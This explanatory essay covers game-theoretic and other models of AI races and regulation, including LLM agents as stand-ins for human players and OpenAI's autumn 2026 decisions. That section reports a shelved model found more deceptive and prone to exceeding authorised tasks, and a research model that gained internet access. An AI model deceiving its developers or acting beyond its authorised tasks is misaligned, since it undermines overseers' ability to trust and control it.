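AI agents are much cheaper to test than people and can play thousands of races. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game to test whether the models behave like people.

They first checked whether an agent could follow the race. In their main test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and looked up single-round payoffs perfectly. But it correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 per cent of the time. It could therefore return a valid choice in every round without correctly tracking who was ahead. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, had already used separate tests of this kind, dividing economic rationality into 64 elements, such as choosing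 a best response.

Qwen's choices also changed when only the presentation of the game changed. A card showing the immediate consequences of each action raised Qwen's share of Unsafe choices from 52 to 61 per cent, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. In another test, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and set the race in different stories. The stories affected Qwen's choices when P meant Safe, but not when Q did.

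The comparison with people used seven other models, so Qwen's failures don't show that those models misunderstood the race. They behaved very differently from each other in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but similar averages can come from different sequences of moves. The researchers grouped similar sequences and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none. Claude Opus 5's average of 33 per cent comes from choosing Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent.

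That sharp response is closer to theory than the human one. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which players copy strategies that earn more. In the reconstruction by Pham and colleagues, the standard version of this model predicts Unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three levels of risk. People chose Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time. To fit the human data, the original researchers had to make copying much less sensitive to payoffs. In the fitted version, a player who compares its strategy with one that earns 50 points more switches to it only 62 per cent of the time.

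Researchers can give AI agents personalities to make them act more like people, but the agents' choices may then simply reflect the instructions. When Pham and colleagues told agents how willing they were to take risks, the share of Unsafe choices differed by 50 to 98 percentage points between the lowest and highest settings, depending on the model. People's willingness to gamble was almost unrelated to their choices in the same race. A modeller who varied the agents' attitude to risk would therefore find a strong effect that is almost absent in people.

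Instructions based on data from people can make language models play more like people. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to play the two centipede games with different endings. Without further instructions, most models played more predictably than people. Giving the models profiles of how much real participants cared about other people's earnings reduced the average gap between the models' choices and people's by 25 per cent in the game that could end with nothing and by 36 per cent in the one with a fair ending. Even so, only two of the eight models matched people better than a coin toss in the game that could end with nothing.

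AI agents are useful for finding ambiguous rules and missing options before an expensive experiment with people. They can't replace the experiment, because a modeller can't know which prompt makes them behave like people without first observing people. Newer models may track a race perfectly and still behave more uniformly than people do. If companies let AI agents make real decisions, modellers will need to predict the agents' own behaviour, so tests should use the same model and instructions as the company.

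### Forecasts of real conflicts

A forecaster modelling a real conflict has to choose the players, moves and payoffs that a laboratory game would already specify. Kesten Green (2002), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations*, tested whether game theorists do this well. He described six real conflicts, with the parties disguised, and asked people to pick the actual outcome from a list.

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
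|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 158 | 64% |

In role-play, participants acted out the conflict as the opposing sides, and their decision served as the forecast. These forecasts were right far more often than the game theorists' forecasts. Role-players may react to each other's anger, pride and threats in ways that are hard to express as payoffs, and they can invent moves that a modeller would leave out.

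Green's result is a reason not to trust an expert merely because the expert knows game theory. It is weaker evidence against game trees, because the 21 game theorists didn't have to draw or solve one. The study also covered only six conflicts, and having many forecasts about the same conflict doesn't make up for that.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has a much longer record of forecasting with a formal model. Experts list the parties to a dispute and estimate each party's position, influence and interest in the issue. The model then simulates how the parties put pressure on each other until they settle. Bueno de Mesquita reports that about 90 per cent of its forecasts were correct, citing an evaluation by the CIA analyst Stanley Feder. Feder found that analysts using ordinary methods were right about as often, but that the model gave the precise outcome about twice as often.

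Critics object that outsiders can't check many of the forecasts or the commercial versions of the model. Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011), in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, had to reconstruct the model from published descriptions. It is also hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the experts who supply the inputs. *The European Union Decides* (Thomson, Stokman and colleagues, 2006) compared several models of European lawmaking and found that an average of the parties' positions, weighted by influence and interest, predicted outcomes better than most of the more elaborate models. A game tree of AI regulation should likewise be tested against simple rules, such as "the developer will do what it did last time". If such a rule predicts equally well, the tree's strategic reasoning adds little to the accuracy of its forecasts.

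### Estimating a game tree from data

With enough past cases, a modeller can estimate payoffs from what players did. In *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict* (1999), Curtis Signorino showed how to do this with quantal response. The modeller specifies the tree, writes a formula for the chance of each choice, and finds the payoffs that make the observed choices most likely.

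If a regulator in the testing-rule game has withdrawn 12 per cent of the untested models it found, the logistic formula implies that *λ* times its gain from tolerating a breach is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The modeller can then calculate what a developer should expect from skipping the test, and use the share of developers that test to estimate developers' payoffs in the same way. The modeller can estimate only the product of *λ* and the payoffs, so cannot distinguish a regulator that cares a great deal but chooses carelessly from one that cares less but chooses carefully.

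Signorino's main argument was that ordinary statistical methods can give badly wrong answers when players anticipate each other. Let *λ* be 1 and vary *D*, the cost of an accident to society, which affects only the regulator's payoffs:

| *D* | Untested models the regulator withdraws | Developers that test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 30 | 2% | 23% |
| 50 | 12% | 45% |
| 70 | 50% | 97% |
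| 90 | 88% | almost 100% |

An analyst would find that harm to society hardly affects developers if the data covered only values of *D* from 10 to 30, but that it has a very large effect if the data covered 50 to 70. A standard logistic regression would describe neither range well because it assumes that each one-unit increase in *D* changes the log-odds of testing by the same amount. The structural estimate avoids this problem because it includes the regulator's response.

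This method still depends on having the right tree. When Signorino used it to re-examine a well-known game-theoretic model of war by Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, he found only modest support for the model. For AI regulation, the greater difficulty is a shortage of cases. Few regulators have yet had to decide whether to withdraw a frontier model, and developers' decisions to skip a test rarely become public.

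### OpenAI's decisions in autumn 2026

Two decisions OpenAI made in September 2026 look surprising if AI companies are simply racing each other. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

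The second decision was about training. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then resumed training without live internet access and added more safety reviews, which it says are slowing its releases.

None of the proposed federal powers to block a model was law at the time, so a direct order under them can't explain either decision. The testing-rule game can account for the shelved release with an extra node after the test. Suppose the test reveals a fault that raises the chance of an accident to 0.34, and shelving the model is worth 0 to the developer. Releasing it is worth 7 − 0.34*L*, where *L* is the developer's loss from an accident. A developer with the original *L* of 20 would still narrowly prefer to release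 the model, but one with an *L* of 21 would shelve it. A company could therefore act quite differently from the invented developer after a bad test, even if it cared only slightly more about accidents.

The shelved release also resembles the trial in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, in which a developer learns something and then decides whether to go ahead. Ordinary commercial caution could explain it equally well, since business customers won't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Companies in the safety-floor game likewise invest in safety without a rule when customers pay for it.

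The training pause fits *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in one respect, because a leading firm in that model may slow down when the danger is high or when it expects its rival to pace. But a firm can also stop for eleven days to repair its security without intending to give up any of its lead. *Racing to Ruin* fits less well, because stopping is permanent in that model, whereas OpenAI resumed training and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decisions don't refute Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI, because it concerns a single release that ends the game, and releasing an ordinary commercial AI model doesn't end it.

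A single case can shift a modeller's confidence without settling which model is right. Suppose a model in which developers fear accidents gives a 60 per cent chance that a company will shelve a release after a bad test, and a pure racing model gives 20 per cent. If the company shelves the release, a modeller who thought the two models equally likely should now put the first at 75 per cent. But if a model based on commercial caution also gives 60 per cent, the modeller can't tell from this case whether the company feared accidents or losing customers. Expectations of new laws or a wish to reassure the public after the calls to pace could also explain the decision.

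The public record is also selective. Companies have some incentive to explain why they shelved a model for safety reasons, but little reason to publicise a disappointing test if they released the model anyway. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to see what several developers did after both good and bad tests, and whether they chose differently when ahead of their rivals than when behind.

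## Choosing between a game tree and other kinds of model

To build a game tree, a modeller needs a full list of moves, their order and payoffs for every player. If one of these is missing, or the question is simple enough not to need them all, another kind of model may give a better answer for less work.

### Decision trees

A decision tree needs one party's options and payoffs, and a probability for each action others might take. It gives the option with the highest expected payoff.

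Suppose the regulator in the testing-rule game has announced its rule and asks an analyst whether to tolerate breaches or make withdrawal automatic. The analyst assumes from past records that half of developers will test in either case.

| Regulator's policy | Decision tree | Game tree |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate breaches | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 | 1 |
| Withdraw automatically | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5 | 4 |

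The decision tree favours toleration, but the game tree favours automatic withdrawal because the developer tests only if it expects to lose an untested model. Better records wouldn't correct the analyst's mistake of assuming that the same share *q* of developers test under both policies. On that assumption, toleration is worth 1 + 3*q* and withdrawal is worth 5*q* − 1, so toleration looks better whenever *q* is below 100 per cent.

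The analyst could instead use a different compliance rate for each policy. If nobody tests when the regulator tolerates breaches, automatic withdrawal is the better policy as long as it makes more than 40 per cent of developers test. The analyst then only has to find out whether compliance would exceed 40 per cent, which may be easier than estimating all of a developer's payoffs.

A decision tree is enough when nobody else will react to the choice. For example, if a lab is deciding whether to run one more test on its own model and the only uncertainty is whether an accident will happen, the tree doesn't need a second player.

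### Adversarial risk analysis

In 2009, David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed a middle way called adversarial risk analysis. Like a decision tree, it is used to advise one party, the client, but the analyst works out the opponent's likely behaviour from the opponent's incentives. The analyst writes down the opponent's decision problem, treating the opponent's payoffs and beliefs as uncertain, and solves it many times with values drawn from plausible ranges. This gives a probability for each of the opponent's actions, which the analyst then puts into the client's decision tree.

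Suppose a law makes withdrawal automatic, but the regulator doesn't know whether the developer believes the law will be applied. If the developer puts the chance of withdrawal at *w*, it values skipping the test at 8(1 − *w*) − 2*w*, or 8 − 10*w*. Testing is worth 6.6, so the developer tests if *w* is above 0.14. If the regulator considers all values of *w* from 0 to 1 equally likely, it should expect the developer to test with probability 0.86. Automatic withdrawal is then worth 0.86 × 4 + 0.14 × (−1) = 3.3 to the regulator. This is less than the 4 in the game tree, where the developer had no doubts, but more than the 1 from toleration.

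The method doesn't require the two sides to share a common prior or know each other's payoffs, which makes it useful to a regulator facing a company it knows little about. It works less well when the company is also analysing the regulator this way, because the analyst then has to model what the company thinks the regulator thinks, and must at some point stop and guess. The method also doesn't solve for an equilibrium, so it is less suitable for a permanent rule that companies will study and adapt to for years.

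### One-shot games

A one-shot game needs options and payoffs for every player, but no order of moves. Solving it gives the equilibria and shows how they change with features of the situation, such as the number of competitors.

An early example for AI is "Racing to the precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites the paper for showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues study a race with much the same structure.

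*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. As an invented example, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and a catastrophe is worth −400 to every firm. With two firms, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, so winning is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50. With five firms, the chance is 25 per cent, and winning is worth 75 − 100 = −25. But a firm that lets a rival win expects −100, so it keeps racing. Tan finds the same result in a model of when to deploy.

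The number of firms also determines whether limits on computing power reduce the risk of catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on that risk reverses at the critical number of firms. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of the research, explains that when there are few firms, extra resources can let them spend more on safety as well as capability. Limiting computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms more dangerous.

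In the model, a company that convincingly commits to slower and safer development leads its rivals to slow down too. But a commitment is a first move, so a modeller would need a game tree to explain why the rivals would believe it.

One-shot games are also common in arguments about the United States and China, where writers disagree about which game the two states are playing. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses the game in its title. A commentary in Fortune (2026) prefers the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. The stag, in part, is the prevention of dangerous mistakes, such as a reckless use of AI in a conflict. Here are one state's payoffs in each game, with invented numbers:

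| State's choice | Prisoner's Dilemma, rival holds back | Prisoner's Dilemma, rival races | Stag hunt, rival holds back | Stag hunt, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The only difference is the payoff from racing alone. If it is 4, each state races regardless of what the other does. If it is 2, each state prefers to do what the other does.

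*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Restraint is rational in the stag hunt for a state that thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back, but it isn't rational in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma above. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) states a similar condition, that each side must be confident enough that the other is also constrained. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on AI development can be verified and independently audited, which could provide that confidence.

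Verification takes several steps, though. One state inspects, the other may hide something, and the first decides how to respond to what it finds. Threats also take several steps. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle it to get a mutual deal. Whether that threat would work depends on what the United States would do if China refused, which a one-shot table doesn't show. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) instead models the rivalry as a series of interactions.

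A one-shot game is a good place to start when the players can't see each other's choices, or when people disagree about the basic payoffs. A large tree is of little use until the modellers have decided, for example, whether racing alone is worth 4 or 2.

### Evolutionary games

In an evolutionary game, players copy strategies that work for others, so they don't need to reason about the future. The modeller specifies one or more populations, the strategies available and the payoffs when players meet. In a common version, each player compares its payoff with that of another player chosen at random. The chance that it copies the other's strategy follows the same logistic formula as in quantal response equilibrium. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random. The model gives the share of time the population spends using each strategy.

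Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, applied this method to a race between AI developers. Unsafe development is *s* times as fast as safe development, but a developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. If the final prize is close and much larger than any earnings along the way, the prize determines almost everything. With *s* at 1.5 and the prize equal to 1 for each round of safe development, a developer's payoffs per round are roughly:

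| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 1.5(1 − *p*) | 0.75(1 − *p*) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 0.5 is more than 0.75(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 0.33. But copying favours safety only if safe developers earn more than unsafe ones in a population split evenly between the two. In that population, safe developers earn 0.25 on average and unsafe ones earn 1.125(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 0.78. The general thresholds are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

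When *p* is between 0.33 and 0.78, developers become unsafe although they would all be better off safe, so regulation can help. Above 0.78, they become safe without regulation. Below 0.33, Han and colleagues argue, regulation does harm by slowing a race that benefits everyone. That last conclusion depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. A regulator that also counted harm to the public would want safety at lower values of *p*.

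The upper threshold lies between the 60 and 90 per cent risks in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. A model of this kind predicts that people will act more safely at the higher risk, but they didn't.

If the prize is far away, steady earnings matter more and safe strategies spread more easily. A conditional strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move, also spreads more easily. When regulators rarely detect unsafe work, the conditional strategy does better against unsafe developers than always being safe.

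Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, added populations of users and regulators. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. If a share *x* of users adopt and a share *y* of developers comply, a regulator's gain from enforcing is

−*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*

where *c* is the cost of enforcement and *v* is the extra cost of punishing an offender. This is always negative, so regulators stop enforcing and developers stop complying, however severe the punishment would have been.

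One remedy is for the government to pay regulators a reward *r* for each offender they catch. The gain from enforcing becomes *x*(1 − *y*)(*r* − *v*) − *c*. If every developer complies, enforcement loses money again because there is nobody to catch. If *c* and *v* are 0.5, *r* is 2.5 and all users adopt, regulators break even when 25 per cent of developers are unsafe. Harsher punishment doesn't change that share, just as larger fines don't reduce breaches in Tsebelis's inspection game.

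The other remedy is to publish regulators' records, so that users can refuse AI from developers with a lax regulator. Regulators in this model receive funding *b* only when users adopt AI, so a lax regulator loses its funding. A regulator then does better by enforcing, even when every developer complies, as long as *b* is greater than *c*.

Buscemi and colleagues gave the same payoffs to AI agents. They set *b* at 4 and tried enforcement costs of 0.5 and 5, so in theory published records should help only at the lower cost. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o became more trusting and compliant when users could see regulators' records, even at the higher cost. At both costs, Mistral Large agents playing users stayed away, and those playing developers and regulators broke the rules. When the agents played ten rounds in a row, the GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators started out cooperative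 and became less so, while cooperation among the Mistral agents fell and then recovered.

These results show that replacing one language model with another can reverse the apparent effect of a policy. They don't test the evolutionary model, because the agents didn't copy successful members of a population. Both language models are also well behind current ones.

Evolutionary games fit large groups of users or small developers better than they fit the leading labs. Two or three labs are too few to treat as a population, and they have staff who try to foresee what regulators will do. *Trust or Check?* (2026) applies the method to a suitable group, people who use the same AI system repeatedly and differ in how often they check its outputs.

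Copying also removes empty threats less reliably than backward induction. In the testing-rule game, a regulator that plans to withdraw untested models earns as much as one that plans to tolerate them, as long as every developer tests. Regulators then have no reason to copy the tolerant one, so the empty threat of withdrawal can survive for a long time by luck.

### Influence diagrams and causal games

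An influence diagram has one node for each variable and arrows showing what depends on what. The version for several players was introduced by Daphne Koller and Brian Milch. Here is the testing-rule game with hidden risk and the rule already in force, leaving out the payoffs:

```
Kind of model ───→ Developer tests? ───→ Regulator withdraws?
      │                   │                       │
      └───────────────────┴────→ Accident? ←──────┘
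```

An arrow into a decision shows what the player knows when it chooses. There is no arrow from the kind of model to the regulator's decision, because the regulator can't see which kind it is. The tree represented this with an information set.

A modeller who uses a diagram still has to supply the probabilities, payoffs and available actions, and the solution is still a set of equilibrium strategies. The diagram's advantage is its smaller size. A tree for ten yes-or-no variables can have 1,024 end points, while a diagram needs ten nodes plus the payoffs. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) shows that a diagram never has to be larger than the equivalent tree and can be exponentially smaller.

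A diagram can also expose empty threats that subgame perfection misses in a tree. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a firm sees whether a job applicant went to university but not whether the applicant is hard-working. As with the regulator's response to hidden risk, no subgame of the tree starts at the firm's decision. But if the firm cares only about education, the diagram shows that the applicant's character is irrelevant to the firm's choice, so the modeller can solve that choice separately. The same would be true of an agency whose payoff depended on whether a developer tested its model, but not on how risky the model was. According to *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024), solving such parts separately can make finding an equilibrium exponentially faster in the best case.

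Trees are clearer than diagrams when different paths contain different decisions. In the original testing-rule game, the regulator responds to a breach only if it announced a rule and the developer broke it. A diagram has one node for this response, so it doesn't show that the decision exists on only one of the four paths.

A causal game is an influence diagram whose arrows represent causes. It can answer three kinds of question, which Fox takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. For AI testing they might be:

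- Do tested models have fewer accidents than untested ones?
- How many accidents would there be if every developer had to test?
- Would this particular accident have happened if the developer had tested?

Causal games also distinguish between changes that players know about when they choose their strategies and changes that come afterwards. For example, if automatic withdrawal surprises a developer that has already decided to skip the test, the regulator gets −1 instead of 4.

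Hammond and colleagues apply the method to a proposal by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. The regulator expected customers to benefit. In the model, two insurers each pay £206 to supply a policy, switching costs a customer £38, and 28 per cent of customers never switch. Without the ban, new customers pay £206 and renewing customers pay £244. With the ban, in the published solution, the larger insurer charges £288 and the smaller one £250, which leaves customers about £29 worse off on average.

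However, those two prices don't seem to be an equilibrium. Customers of the larger insurer who are willing to switch would pay £288 whether they stay or leave, counting the cost of switching. If they stay, the smaller insurer could win them all by charging £1 less. If they leave, the larger insurer could keep them by charging £1 less. Either cut would more than double the profit of the insurer that made it. The example is therefore more useful as a guide to setting up the question than as evidence against the ban.

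Hammond and colleagues also acknowledge that in a model this small, analysing the ban mostly means solving a slightly different game, which can also be done with a tree. Causal games become more useful when a model has many variables that each affect only a few others, or when someone wants to know what caused a past accident.

### Policy exercises

In a policy exercise, people play the parties and invent their own moves. The designers supply roles, a starting situation and rules for deciding what happens. The exercise produces a story and the players' reasons for their moves.

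Intelligence Rising is an exercise about the race to build radically transformative AI. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything it thinks of, and decides how to spend its research effort. The teams choose without seeing each other's decisions, and can keep some of their own secret afterwards. A facilitator then decides what happens.

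Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In the games, spying and cyberattacks were widespread, and players very often stole the weights or secret algorithms of a rival's AI. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it internally. Governments usually had to impose cooperation, and deception was common even after an agreement. When one bloc was about to win the race, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI.

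A modeller can easily leave out moves like these. A tree in which two labs choose only between racing and pacing has no branch for stealing the other's model, although theft could erase a lead overnight. The military attacks resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, but they were the players' own decisions rather than the result of payoffs a modeller chose. Teams also often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which is a reason to check models that end the game at the first deployment.

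However, the stories don't provide probabilities. The three facilitators helped to design the exercise, ran the games and wrote up the results. They regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions aren't independent. Records written at the time cover only 17 of the 43 games, and many of the players already worked on AI or were interested in its risks.

The moderator's judgement also affects the outcome. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A modeller who used this sequence in a tree would need separate evidence for that probability, because the link between the ban and an invasion came from the moderator.

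An exercise is most useful before anyone draws a tree, when the list of moves is still uncertain. It can also help the modeller find missing moves afterwards. For example, if players in the testing-rule game kept asking to release the model abroad, the tree would need a branch for that move.

### Scenario trees

A scenario tree shows how events might unfold, without payoffs and often without probabilities. Building one requires only a list of uncertain events and decisions, and produces a set of possible futures to prepare for. Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace scenario analysis to the strategist Herman Kahn and others in the 1960s. The best-known success of scenario analysis came in the 1973 oil crisis, which Shell handled much better than its competitors after using scenarios to plan.

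The testing-rule game was a scenario tree before it had any numbers, and a regulator could have used its nine end points for planning at that stage. Withdrawal requires a procedure for moving users to another product, and four end points require an emergency response to an accident. The regulator needs these plans whatever it believes about the developer's motives.

A scenario tree has no payoffs, so readers can't use it to work out which branch a player would choose. Withdrawal looks as possible as any other ending until the payoffs show that the regulator would never choose it. Readers may also take the number of branches as a sign of how likely something is. Five of the nine endings involve no accident, but that proportion depends on how the tree is drawn, not on the risk.

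### The choices side by side

| Model | What goes in | What comes out | When to choose it over a game tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | one party's options and payoffs, chances for everything else | its best option | nobody else will react |
| Adversarial risk analysis | the same, plus a range of guesses about an opponent's payoffs and beliefs | the best option for one party | the client knows little about its opponent |
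| One-shot game | options and payoffs for every player | equilibria | players can't see each other's choices, or the basic payoffs are in dispute |
| Evolutionary game | populations, strategies, payoffs and a rule for copying | how common each strategy becomes | many players learn from others' success |
| Influence diagram or causal game | variables, their links, probabilities and payoffs | equilibria, and effects of changes | there are many variables with few links, or the question is about causes |
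| Policy exercise | roles, a starting situation and a facilitator | stories and unexpected moves | the list of moves is uncertain |
| Scenario tree | possible events and decisions | futures to prepare for | the aim is to plan for several futures, not to predict choices |
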